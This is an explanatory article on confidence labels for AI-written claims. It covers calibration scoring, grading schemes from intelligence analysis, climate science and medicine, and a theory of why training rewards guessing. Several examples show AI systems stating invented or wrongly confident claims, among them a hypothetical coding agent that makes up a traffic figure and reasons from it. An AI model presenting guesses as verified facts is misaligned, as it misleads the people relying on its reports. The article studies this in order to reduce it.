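# Confidence labels on AI-generated work, and why models fill gaps with guesses

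## Claims, confidence and how confidence is scored

A confidence label is a grade, such as HIGH, MEDIUM, LOW or UNKNOWN, attached to a single claim in AI-generated work. A claim is one statement that a person can check on its own, such as a growth rate, a date or the assertion that a piece of code passed its test. People who use AI-written reports, answers and code ask for these labels because they rarely have time to check everything and want to know what to check first. The labels can help only if they correspond reasonably closely to whether the claims are true, and meteorologists developed ways to measure that kind of agreement long before language models existed.

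An analyst might ask a chatbot for a one-page memo on economic growth in the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, and get back a memo with a dozen figures. Eleven match the official statistics. The twelfth, a growth rate for Italy, has no source; the model produced a number of about the right size. It is worded like the others and also given to one decimal place, so the analyst cannot tell from the prose which figure is wrong. A specific answer without adequate support is a guess, and a plausible guess that turns out false is usually called a hallucination.

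The memo is imaginary, but the problem occurs in practice. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*, a paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), tested chatbots on official statistics and found that they often gave plausible but wrong figures. According to Conversable Economist's *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026), the IMF team asked ChatGPT for G7 growth rates from 2018 to 2025, taken from the latest issue of the fund's *World Economic Outlook*. It was right 34% of the time when they repeated the request within one conversation and 17% of the time when they started a new conversation for each request. With the publication loaded, accuracy was 14%, though that figure rests on only five prompts. Such errors can affect official decisions before anyone catches them. West Midlands Police used a false claim to help justify banning supporters of the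 Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham, and the chief constable later told MPs that it came from Microsoft's Copilot, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*.

### How a language model comes to write a claim

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next, given all the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After the words "Italy's economy grew by", several figures will have some probability, and the software will pick one whether or not the correct figure was much more probable than the others. True and false figures look alike because the same procedure produces both.

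During pretraining, one stage of building the model, developers train it to predict the next token in a body of text that runs to hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens, according to *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026). The model learns the distribution of language in that text, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), and a sentence can be likely under that distribution without being true.

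Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers first train it further on curated dialogues in which an assistant answers well. Then they commonly use reinforcement learning, which rewards wanted outputs and penalises unwanted ones. The reward may come from human preferences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that it may also come from an automatic check when an answer can be verified, as in mathematics or code. Developers also train many recent models to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer.

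*Who Put the I in AI?* points out that nobody inspects the model's internal states during post-training. When an assistant writes "I am 90% sure", it generates those tokens the same way it generated the growth rate. Unless developers have specifically rewarded accurate statements of confidence, there is no particular reason to treat the 90% as a measurement.

### Where a confidence signal comes from

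*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three sources of confidence signals in large language models (LLMs): token probabilities, stated confidence and behaviour.

A model assigns a probability to every token it writes, so this measure of confidence needs no extra prompt. If a figure takes three tokens, with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the figure has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Long answers get low products simply because they are long, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, here about 0.71. A bigger problem is that the probabilities apply to wording, so "grew by 0.7%" and "expanded 0.7%" split the probability between them although they make the same claim. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) also notes that commercial services may not give users access to the probabilities.

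Stated confidence is the level of certainty expressed in a model's output, as a number, a word or a label. Anyone can ask for it on nearly any task. Its drawback, according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, is that it doesn't separate whether the model has registered its own uncertainty from whether its output expresses that uncertainty accurately.

Behaviour covers hedging, expressions of doubt and abstention (declining to answer). One can also ask a model the same question several times and compare the answers. If it gives five different growth rates for Italy in five attempts, that is good evidence of guessing. Identical answers are weaker evidence that the model knows the figure, since it can repeat a mistake.

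These signals can disagree, and even a single signal can change with how researchers measure it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had given to four sets of questions and changed only the text before the answers. The same answers had a mean token score of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which also asked for a probability. A token probability therefore means little unless researchers report the context they computed it in. The analyst with the memo doesn't see token probabilities and has to rely on what the model wrote.

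### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that 80% of the claims made with 80% confidence are true. Calibration is a property of a set of claims, because a single claim is either true or false. Discrimination, a different property, is how well confidence separates true claims from false ones.

Suppose a model has written a longer report with 95 labelled claims, and someone has checked them all. Scoring the labels requires numbers, so HIGH here means 90%, MEDIUM 60% and LOW 30%. The example leaves out UNKNOWN because it is an abstention and has no probability.

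| Label | Read as | Claims | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIGH | 90% | 60 | 54 | 6 | 90% |
| MEDIUM | 60% | 25 | 15 | 10 | 60% |
| LOW | 30% | 10 | 3 | 7 | 30% |
| All | | 95 | 72 | 23 | 75.8% |

The labels are perfectly calibrated. Real data would rarely be this neat, because with only ten LOW claims, a well-calibrated system could easily have anywhere from one to five that are true.

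The model would also be perfectly calibrated if it put 75.8% on every claim, because that share of the 95 claims is true, but this wouldn't help the reader choose which claims to check. Suppose she has time to check 35. With the labels, she checks the MEDIUM and LOW claims and finds 17 of the 23 false ones. If every claim were marked 75.8%, she would have to pick at random and could expect to find eight or nine.

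### The Brier score

A measure that Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed for weather forecasts does register the difference. In its modern form it is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of claims, pᵢ is the confidence in claim i, and yᵢ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A lower score is better. Each true HIGH claim adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each false one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the HIGH group adds 54 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81 = 5.4. The MEDIUM group adds 6.0 and the LOW group 2.1. Dividing the total of 13.5 by the 95 claims gives a score of about 0.142. If every claim were given 75.8% confidence, the score would be about 0.183.

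Brier's own illustration has the same shape. A forecaster gave ten probabilities of rain, and it rained three times. The varied forecasts scored 0.19, whereas a flat 30% on every occasion would have scored 0.42. (Brier added up the errors for rain and for no rain, so these numbers are double what the modern formula gives.)

The squaring has a useful consequence. If a claim has probability q of being true and the model states p, the expected score is

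(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and the model's choice of p affects only the first term. Stating p = q makes that term zero. For a claim with a 60% chance of being true, an honest 60% costs 0.24 on average, while a boastful 90% costs 0.33. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to hedge or play the system, and he remarked that anyone who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them was "fooling nobody but himself".

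The gap between 0.142 and 0.183 has an exact explanation. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives a standard decomposition of the score:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the confidence in each group and the share of that group that is true. Despite its name, it is a penalty, so a larger value makes the score worse. Resolution is the spread of those shares around the overall share, and it lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share, and for 75.8% it is 0.758 × 0.242 ≈ 0.183. Both ways of marking the 95 claims have a reliability penalty of zero. The three labels have a resolution of about 0.041, which lowers the score from 0.183 to 0.142. Marking every claim 75.8% gives a resolution of zero, so the score stays at 0.183.

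Because the score mixes these parts, a lower Brier score does not prove better calibration. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024) makes this point using the same decomposition. People often read the score that way anyway. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tests 15 models on multiple-choice questions, treats lower Brier scores as better calibration, though the measure does not strictly support that reading. Its baseline is still useful for comparison. Someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence can expect a score of 0.1875.

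Scores from different material are also hard to compare. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) shows that when 90% of outcomes are positive, forecasting 90% for every case scores 0.09. So on an easy report, where most claims are true, a model that gives every claim the same confidence could score better than the informative labels in the 95-claim example. A score of zero is also an unrealistic target. In one of Hoessly's simulations, the forecaster stated the true probability for each of 300 cases, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the median score was still 0.167. If each of the 95 claims had a 75.8% chance of being true, labelling them all 75.8% would be the best possible forecast. Those labels wouldn't help a reader decide what to check, because every claim would be equally likely to be wrong.

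### Expected calibration error and AUROC

Expected calibration error, or ECE, isolates calibration. One sorts claims into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

In this formula, n_b is the number of claims in bin b, accuracy_b is the share of them that are true, and confidence_b is their average confidence. When claims have confidence labels, each label is a bin. ECE is zero both for the three labels and for a flat 75.8% on every claim, so a model can get a perfect ECE by stating its overall accuracy every time.

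The choice of bins can change the ECE. If 48 of the HIGH claims and 21 of the MEDIUM claims had been true, HIGH would have been overconfident by 10 points and MEDIUM underconfident by 24, for an ECE of 0.126. If the two groups shared one bin, the errors would cancel exactly and the ECE would be zero. In practice the effect may be small. When Kim and Kang switched between ways of estimating ECE, the difference between token and stated confidence changed by only 0.005 to 0.027, far less than it changed with the context.

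AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. The 72 true and 23 false claims make 1,656 pairs. The true claim has the higher label in 1,023 pairs, the false claim has the higher label in 138, and the two tie in 495. That gives (1,023 + 247.5) / 1,656 ≈ 0.77. If every claim were labeled 75.8%, every pair would tie and AUROC would be 0.5, which is chance.

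Reading the labels as 80%, 50% and 20% leaves AUROC at 0.77, because AUROC depends only on their order, but raises ECE from zero to 0.10. The Brier score rises only from 0.142 to 0.152, because it squares the gap of 0.1, which adds 0.01.

However, whether stated confidence or the token score performs better can depend on how the token score is measured. In Kim and Kang's experiment, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. For the same answers, the token score's AUROC was 0.568 when measured after the bare question and 0.757 when measured after the original prompt.

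All these measures need only a confidence and a verdict for each claim. Most benchmarks already supply both, yet Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public technical reports and model cards for recent releases from nine model families. They offer this as an illustration, not a full survey. Free-running text is harder to score because it isn't obvious which unit to judge as correct or what confidence to assign it. One way to get both is to split the text into claims that can be checked separately.

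### When only 42 of the HIGH claims are true

Now suppose the labels stay the same, but only 42 of the 60 HIGH claims turn out to be true. HIGH still stands for 90%, but 70% of the claims with that label are true. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since a system that was really 90% accurate would almost never do so badly on 60 claims.

| | Labels, 54 HIGH true | 75.8% on every claim | Labels, 42 HIGH true |
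|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.142 | 0.183 | 0.243 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.126 |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

Each of the twelve extra errors raises a claim's penalty from 0.01 to 0.81. Average confidence is still 75.8%, but accuracy has dropped to 63.2%, and those 12.6 points of overconfidence account for the whole ECE. Assigning 63.2% confidence to every claim would now score about 0.233, which is slightly better than the labels score when taken at face value.

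The labels still carry some information. A reader who learned from past checks to treat HIGH as a 70% chance of being true would lower the Brier score to about 0.218. This would fix the calibration but leave AUROC at 0.61, because HIGH and MEDIUM claims are now true at similar rates, 70% and 60%, and changing the probability assigned to each label doesn't make them easier to distinguish. A reader who hasn't learned this and checks only the 35 claims not labeled HIGH would leave 18 false statements in the report, up from six.

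## What HIGH, MEDIUM, LOW and UNKNOWN can mean

In the report with 95 claims, HIGH stood for 90% because the example needed a number. Labels in real reports usually don't include one, and whoever attached them may not have had a probability in mind. HIGH beside a growth rate could mean that the figure is very probably right, or that it comes from a good source. The two often, but not always, go together.

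When MEDIUM states only how likely a claim is to be true, readers can't tell from the label whether the claim is worth checking. For example, an economist who has studied all the published data might see a 60% chance that Canada's economy will grow by more than 1.5% next year, and further reading would hardly change her estimate. Suppose a chatbot recalls last year's growth rate without looking it up, and figures recalled this way are also right 60% of the time. MEDIUM fits both claims, but anyone can settle the second in a minute by opening the official release.

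Intelligence analysts, climate scientists and medical reviewers write for people who have to act on uncertain claims, and each profession has published rules for grading those claims.

### Likelihood and confidence in US intelligence

US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them. Under the directive, analysts state how likely an event is and, separately, how confident they are in the basis for that judgment. They must express likelihood in fixed terms, each tied to a percentage range. "Likely", for example, means 55–80%. Confidence may rest on the logic and evidence, including the quantity and quality of sources, and on the analyst's understanding of the topic. To avoid confusion, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the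 same sentence.

Analysts must also distinguish what their sources reported from what they assumed or concluded. When analysts use an assumption to fill an important gap in the information, they should state it and explain what would follow if it proved wrong. This may be the directive's most useful rule for AI-written work, since a guess is often an unstated assumption that fills a gap.

ICD 203 gives percentages for seven bands of likelihood but does not define high, moderate or low confidence. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) reproduces a set of definitions from the Director of National Intelligence. High confidence generally means high-quality information from multiple sources. Moderate confidence means credible and plausible information that is not good enough, or not corroborated enough, for a higher level. Low confidence means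 that the information is doubtful, fragmentary or poorly corroborated, or that the sources are questionable.

A paper by the National Intelligence University (2024), based on information up to April 2019, reports that without a common definition, most agencies agreed on three levels but disagreed on the criteria. All of them put most weight on sourcing, while some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Analysts appeared to default to "moderate" for most products, which makes the label about as uninformative as putting 75.8% on every claim. A former analyst writing in The Cipher Brief also criticizes the likelihood scale as prone to misunderstanding and to apathy among analysts, though that is one person's experience.

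The National Intelligence University also describes likelihood and confidence as "separate but not separable". Its example of nonsense is an analyst who writes that one imaginary country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow, but reports low confidence in that judgment. Weak evidence cannot support near certainty, but strong evidence can support even odds, as with a coin that someone has tossed ten thousand times. Confidence in the basis for a judgment therefore limits how extreme the likelihood can sensibly be, but does not determine it.

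### Evidence and agreement in climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) tells authors to start by rating the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then use those ratings to judge their confidence on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". This step involves judgment, and the same pair of ratings can lead to different confidence levels, so authors must also write a traceable account that describes the evidence and explains how they reached the finding.

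Confidence on this scale is explicitly not a probability. The IPCC uses separate terms for likelihood, and their probability bands differ from those in ICD 203. The table lists both scales from least to most likely, but terms in the same row are not equivalent.

| ICD 203 | Band | IPCC | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | very unlikely | 0–10% |
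| unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | unlikely | 0–33% |
| roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | about as likely as not | 33–66% |
| likely, probable | 55–80% | likely | 66–100% |
| very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | very likely | 90–100% |
| almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | virtually certain | 99–100% |

An event with a 60% chance is "likely" to a US intelligence analyst and "about as likely as not" to an IPCC author. The IPCC's bands also overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". If an AI report uses such words without naming a scale, the reader has to guess which one applies.

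The IPCC rules are stricter than ICD 203 about when authors may state a likelihood. Authors who state one should have high or very high confidence in it. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they assign no confidence level and report only the ratings for evidence and agreement. Mastrandrea and colleagues also forbid using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. For example, someone who has no idea whether a library supports a feature has no grounds for saying the chance is 50%.

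Even this much guidance has not produced uniform labels. *Confident, likely, or both?*, Janzwood's study of three later IPCC reports, notes criticism that authors applied the framework inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report and that the differences between the framework's scales remain unclear.

### GRADE

Medical reviewers mostly use a single grade. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a system for rating the evidence on each outcome of a treatment. In the GRADE Working Group's *GRADE Handbook*, a high grade means reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. A moderate grade means the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different. A low grade means it may well be substantially different, and a very low grade means it probably is. The grades describe how far to trust an estimate,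 but reviewers choose them by examining the evidence behind it.

Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, set out the procedure for Cochrane, a network that publishes reviews of medical research. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from other studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then look for five reasons to move down:

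- bias in how researchers ran the studies
- unexplained differences between their results
- indirectness, where the studies cover different patients, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question
- imprecision
- publication bias, where unwelcome results never appear in print

Each problem usually lowers the rating by one level, and a very severe one lowers it by two. Reviewers can raise it for a large effect, for an effect that grows with the dose, or when every plausible bias would have worked against the observed result.

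One example covers nine trials of compression stockings on long flights. The evidence that the stockings prevent symptomless clots in deep veins gets a high grade. The grade is moderate for clots in superficial veins, because the range of plausible effects includes no effect. It is low for swelling, because nobody had validated the measurement and the people in the trials knew who wore stockings. Clots with symptoms get no grade in the table because none of the 2,821 participants developed one, so there was no effect to estimate.

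Two reviewers who follow the procedure may still disagree. The handbook says that GRADE's merit is that it makes judgments explicit rather than reproducible. Cochrane requires reviewers to justify every grade in writing and recommends that two people assess the evidence independently before agreeing on a grade.

The GRADE handbook does not treat expert opinion as a category of evidence. Experts interpret evidence, and reviewers should describe what that evidence is. A model's unsupported assertion should not count as evidence either. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* now defines certainty as certainty that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. The same trials could therefore justify a high grade for "stockings reduce swelling" and a low one for "stockings reduce swelling by 4.7 points". A confidence label on AI-written work likewise applies only to the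 claim exactly as worded, and a more precise claim needs more support.

### Rules that users write for AI agents

An AI agent is a model that works in steps, using tools to do things like read files, search the web or run commands. Users can give an agent standing instructions in a file, and some of these files include rules about confidence. The files show what people want from labels, but they contain no measurements of whether the rules make the labels more accurate.

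Agent Skills' *Confidence Levels*, an instruction file for Anthropic's model Claude, expresses confidence in percentages. Up to 30% is speculation, 31–60% is plausible, 61–85% is likely, 86–94% is high confidence, and 95% or more is confirmed. If the figure is below 95%, the agent must explain why it isn't 100%. If it is below 80%, the agent must also gather more evidence, if it can, before answering. Under the file's scoring rule, the agent starts at 50%, adds 15 to 25 points for direct evidence such as a log entry, subtracts 15 to 25 for a critical assumption that nobody has verified, and makes other adjustments of this kind.

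The scoring rule looks more exact than it is. In the file's own model answer about a failing database, the agent reports 40%, but the listed adjustments (+15, +10, −25, −15 and −10) bring 50% down to 25%. In another, the adjustments give 70% but the reported figure is 75%. An agent that found every kind of supporting evidence and took the largest bonus for each would reach 115%. The written reasons are still useful because each one gives the reader something to check.

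*Source Truth*, a collection of rules for software projects, instead recommends marking claims in a code review as observed, inferred, assumed or unknown where the level of evidence matters. Each mark records what someone did to check the claim. An agent's record of commands shows whether it ran a test, so another person can confirm the mark without trusting the agent's sense of certainty. But the mark alone doesn't show how likely the claim is to be true, because an inference can be nearly certain and someone can misread what they observed.

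Some users ban hedging. Glama's *Claude Code Instructions*, written for Anthropic's coding agent, forbid "probably", "maybe" and "might be", and require the agent to check with a tool before claiming that a file exists or a feature works. This is sensible when a tool can answer the question, since reading a file takes less effort than debating whether it is there. The ban works badly for questions no tool can answer, such as why a customer cancelled last month, because the instructions offer no wording for a partly supported explanation. The agent can only state the explanation as fact or leave it out.

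Other rules tell the reader what to do about the uncertainty that remains. *Why it makes things up* includes a prompt that asks a model to list every name, date, number, quotation and citation in a draft it has written, rate each one High, Medium or Low, and mark whether it may have guessed. It also advises readers to check every Medium and Low item and spot-check the Highs, because a model can be wrong about its own confidence. *Estimative Language*, from a manual for analysts of computer attacks, adds a "Cannot assess" entry outside the likelihood scale. An analyst who uses it records a gap and assigns someone to collect the missing information.

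An AI-assisted research log shows that a High confidence label can be attached to a wrong verdict. *R0002/2026-03-13/C001 — Assessment* (2026), which checked some statements about ICD 203, concluded that "remote" is not one of the directive's terms. It rated its confidence High because an official web page and several secondary sources agreed. But the web page was a summary, and the directive's own table includes "remote" as an alternative to "almost no chance". The log's overview page, *R0002/2026-03-13/C001* (2026), still lists "remote" as an error to correct.

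Later that month, *C009 — ICD 203 Seven-Point Probability Scale* (2026), another entry in the same log, gave the correct terms. A companion entry, *C001 — ICD 203 Defines Nine Tradecraft Standards* (2026), rated its claim at 95–99% and explained that the rating was below 100% because the run had been unable to read the directive's full PDF and had relied on secondary sources. A reader of that note knows which document to check. With a similar note on the earlier entry, a reader could have caught the mistake in a minute.

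Good labelling is still uncommon in AI research on intelligence work. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) surveys AI tools for analysing public information. It sets a standard in which every claim has a traceable source, confidence levels are calibrated, disagreements between sources are visible and an analyst reviews the result. None of the papers it covers showed a language-model system that fully met this standard.

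### Four labels that two people can apply alike

For two people to choose the same label, the rule has to depend on things they can both see, such as whether a command ran, which page the agent read and which version of the software that page describes. They can't see how sure the model was. GRADE's method of setting a starting level and giving reasons to raise or lower it suits such a rule well.

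A claim starts at HIGH if someone tested it directly or read it in an authoritative source. It starts at MEDIUM if someone inferred it from specific evidence, and at LOW if it is a name, date or figure that a model recalled and nobody looked up. The claim drops one level, though never below LOW, for each of these problems: the source covers a different version, date or place; credible sources conflict; or another explanation fits the evidence about as well. It rises one level if an independent line of evidence supports it, but two web pages that copied the same press release count as only one line of evidence.

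| Label | Support | Expected share true | What the reader does |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIGH | A direct test or an authoritative source covers the claim as worded, with no unresolved problem | about 90% | Uses it, with spot checks and a full check where an error would be costly |
| MEDIUM | Specific evidence supports the claim, with one gap that the writer can name | about 60% | Closes the gap before relying on it |
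| LOW | Something favours this answer, but the support is weak or other answers fit about as well | about 30% | Treats it as a lead to investigate and does not act on it |
| UNKNOWN | Nothing available favours one answer over another | none | Obtains the missing information |

Each label should include a few words on its basis, such as "ran the test" or "documentation for version 4". The percentages are predictions, and anyone who keeps a record of checked claims can test them and adjust the numbers or the rules. The 30% for LOW suits questions with many possible answers, such as the cause of a fault. A weakly supported answer to a yes-or-no question would have odds nearer 50%, so those claims need a separate tally. Statements that nobody would dispute need no label. Mastrandrea and colleagues similarly let authors state a finding as fact when the evidence for it is overwhelming.

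UNKNOWN means there is no answer to assign a probability to, so it doesn't belong on the same scale as LOW. A LOW claim gives an answer and some reason to prefer it to the alternatives, and the next step is to test that answer. For an UNKNOWN, someone has to find out who has the information, because testing a guess would waste time.

Recalled figures are the hardest to label, because a figure may have appeared many times in the model's training data or may be a guess. LOW is a reasonable default, with the note "from memory". If repeated attempts produce different figures, the model's recall gives no reason to prefer any of them, and the label should be UNKNOWN.

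An agent can also use UNKNOWN as an excuse to avoid difficult judgments. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid such judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong, and an agent that marks every awkward point UNKNOWN avoids mistakes but is of little use. One remedy is to require the agent to state, for each UNKNOWN, what it looked for and where the answer probably is.

### The labels on a code change

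Suppose some customers of an online shop are logged out halfway through payment, and a developer asks an agent to fix this. The agent changes the code that renews login tokens (short-lived passes that show a customer has signed in) and adds a database lookup to every payment request. It then reports on four points.

| Point | Basis | Label | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new test for token renewal passes | The agent ran it | HIGH | None |
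| The payment library retries a failed request once | Official documentation for version 4; the shop uses version 5 | MEDIUM | Read the page for version 5 |
| Two browser tabs renewing a token at the same moment caused the lost logins | Inferred from times in the error log; clocks that disagree between servers would leave the same pattern | LOW | Try to reproduce the fault with two tabs |
| Number of payment requests per day | The agent has no access to traffic data | UNKNOWN | Ask the operations team |

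The claim about the library starts at HIGH because the agent read it in the official documentation, then drops to MEDIUM because the documentation covers an older version. The claim about the cause starts at MEDIUM because it is an inference, then drops to LOW because another explanation fits equally well.

HIGH in the top row covers only the sentence about the test. The claim that the fault is fixed depends on the inferred cause, so it deserves no more than LOW unless the change would also address the other possible causes. This is easy to overlook when a passing test appears beside a confident explanation.

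Now suppose the agent writes the same report without labels and fills the gap:

> The new test for token renewal passes. The payment library retries a failed request once. Two browser tabs renewing a token at the same moment caused the lost logins. The shop handles about 40,000 payment requests a day, so the extra database lookup will not slow it down.

All four sentences sound equally certain. The invented figure looks the most precise, and the agent has already drawn a conclusion from it. At 40,000 requests a day, the shop would get about one every two seconds, and an extra lookup would hardly matter. If the true figure is four million, the database would have to handle about 46 extra lookups a second, and someone should measure the effect before release.

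Marking the 40,000 as LOW would not fix the report, because the agent has no evidence for that number over any other, and people tend to reason from a number once they have read it. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn IPCC authors that they can anchor their estimates on earlier values more than is justified. A better last sentence would be: "The change adds one database lookup to every payment request; daily traffic is UNKNOWN, and the operations team should have the figure."

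### Combining labels along an argument

Labels on individual claims do not carry over automatically to a conclusion that needs several of them at once. Suppose an agent recommends deleting an old login module because nothing uses it any more. Its reasons are that no other file in the project refers to the module, that no scheduled job calls it and that no outside service connects to it. Each claim is HIGH, at 90%. If the three are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, the probability that all of them are true is

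0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

or about 73%. The recommendation rests on three HIGH claims and has more than one chance in four of being wrong. With seven such premises the probability would fall below half, to about 48%.

With these three premises, the conclusion's probability lies between 70% and 90%, depending on how often their errors occur together. If the errors always occurred together, for instance because the agent took all three claims from one outdated inventory, the probability would be 90%. If they never did, the three 10% risks would add up to 30%, leaving 70%. The argument also assumes that there is no fourth way to use the module. If all four premises are independent and each has a 90% chance of being true, the probability drops to about 66%.

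The label of a conclusion's weakest premise can serve as a ceiling on how well the evidence supports a decision. GRADE has a rule of this kind for clinical recommendations, which sets the overall grade to the lowest grade among the outcomes that are critical to the decision. If the evidence that a treatment prevents infections is graded high and the evidence on antibiotic resistance is graded low, the overall grade is low whenever the panel regards resistance as critical. The rule doesn't work as an estimate of probability, because it would label a conclusion from three HIGH premises HIGH, however many separate chances of error they bring.

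A single weaker premise makes a large difference. If one of the HIGH claims were MEDIUM, at 60%, the product would be about 49%. If one premise is UNKNOWN, the product can't be calculated, but the agent can still write a conditional conclusion: "if no outside service connects to the module, it is safe to delete". The developer then knows that the decision depends on whether such a service exists. The IPCC guidance similarly recommends that, when findings depend on other findings, authors evaluate and report the certainty of each separately.

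Each of the three premises would need a probability of about 97% to bring the deletion back to 90%. Testing the conclusion directly may take less work. The developer could switch the module off in a test copy of the system for a week and watch for failures, although this would miss any service that connects only to the live system.

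## Theory: why training and scoring reward guesses

The agent that invented the figure of 40,000 payment requests a day could have written UNKNOWN. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain why models so often make up an answer instead in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, seven months after its preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of its four authors did the work at OpenAI.

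They argue that pretraining produces models that make up facts, even when every sentence in the training data is true. Post-training could correct this, but developers compare models mainly on tests where a guess may earn a point and "I don't know" never does. The argument about pretraining is based on a theorem, while the one about tests combines arithmetic with a claim about how developers use the scores.

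### From writing text to judging it

Kalai and colleagues consider every plausible text of some kind, such as every sentence that gives a person a birthday. Some of these texts are valid and the rest are errors. A pretrained model gives each text a probability, and its error rate is the total probability of the errors. The model has learned from a finite sample of a larger body of source text, and they assume the source contains no errors.

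They connect writing with a task that looks easier, which is judging whether a given text is valid. Half of the test for this task consists of valid texts, in the same proportions as in the source, and the other half consists of random errors. Any language model can take the test. The rule is to accept a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and to reject it otherwise. Let err be the model's error rate in writing and err_iiv the share of the test that the rule gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Then

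err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when each question has many wrong answers, as with birthdays, where 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model writes texts above the threshold and how often those texts occur in the source.

The rule can fail in two ways, and both imply that the model writes errors. If the rule accepts an error, that error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, and the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its share of the test. If the rule rejects valid texts that make up 20% of the source, those texts are 10% of the test. A model with δ = 0 must then give 20% of its probability to texts below the threshold. The valid texts among them can have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, because each has a probability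 of at most 1/|E|, so the rest of the 20% goes to errors.

### A source with 100 birthdays

Suppose the source states the birthdays of 100 people, each equally often, and the training data cover only 80 of them. There are 100 valid statements and 36,400 possible errors. A model that has learned the 80 birthdays gives each a probability of 1%. It has no information about the other 20 people, so it spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the 7,300 statements it could make about them. Each of those gets a probability of 1/36,500, just below the threshold of 1/36,400.

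The rule therefore rejects the 20 valid statements that were missing from the training data, which are 10% of the test, and gets everything else right. The model writes the 80 familiar birthdays 80% of the time, which matches their share of the source, so δ is zero. The bound comes to 0.2 − 100/36,400 ≈ 0.197. The model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365 ≈ 0.199, since one guess in 365 is right by luck.

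If the model writes "I don't know" in place of those guesses, it makes no errors. Texts above the threshold then account for everything it writes but still only 80% of the source, so δ is 0.2 and the bound falls just below zero. The bound now allows zero errors because the model is no longer calibrated. The same would be true of a model that only repeated the 80 birthdays from its training data.

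*Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), the notes to a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, checks the bound against more extreme cases. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never errs, and its δ is close to 1. A model that matches the source perfectly has no errors and no miscalibration, but would need a prohibitive amount of training data.

### Calibration after pretraining

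The bound would matter little if pretrained models were badly calibrated, because a large δ cancels it. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero by minimising cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p̂(x), where p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to a text x that actually occurs. A text with a probability of 1% has a loss of about 4.6, and one with a probability of 1/36,500 has a loss of about 10.5. The abstaining model in the example gives 20 real birthdays zero probability, so its loss on new text from the source is infinite, far worse than the guessing model's.

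In the general proof, we raise the probability of every text above the threshold by the same tiny percentage, then rescale so that the total is still 1. This changes the loss at a rate whose size is exactly δ. If δ is not zero, either this adjustment or its reverse lowers the loss, and further training should make that change. The proof describes what training tends towards, and it assumes a model flexible enough to make the adjustment.

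Adding "I don't know" answers to the training data doesn't solve the problem. A calibrated model learns how often writers give that answer to a given question. Writers give it when they lack the answer themselves, which has little to do with whether the model lacks it.

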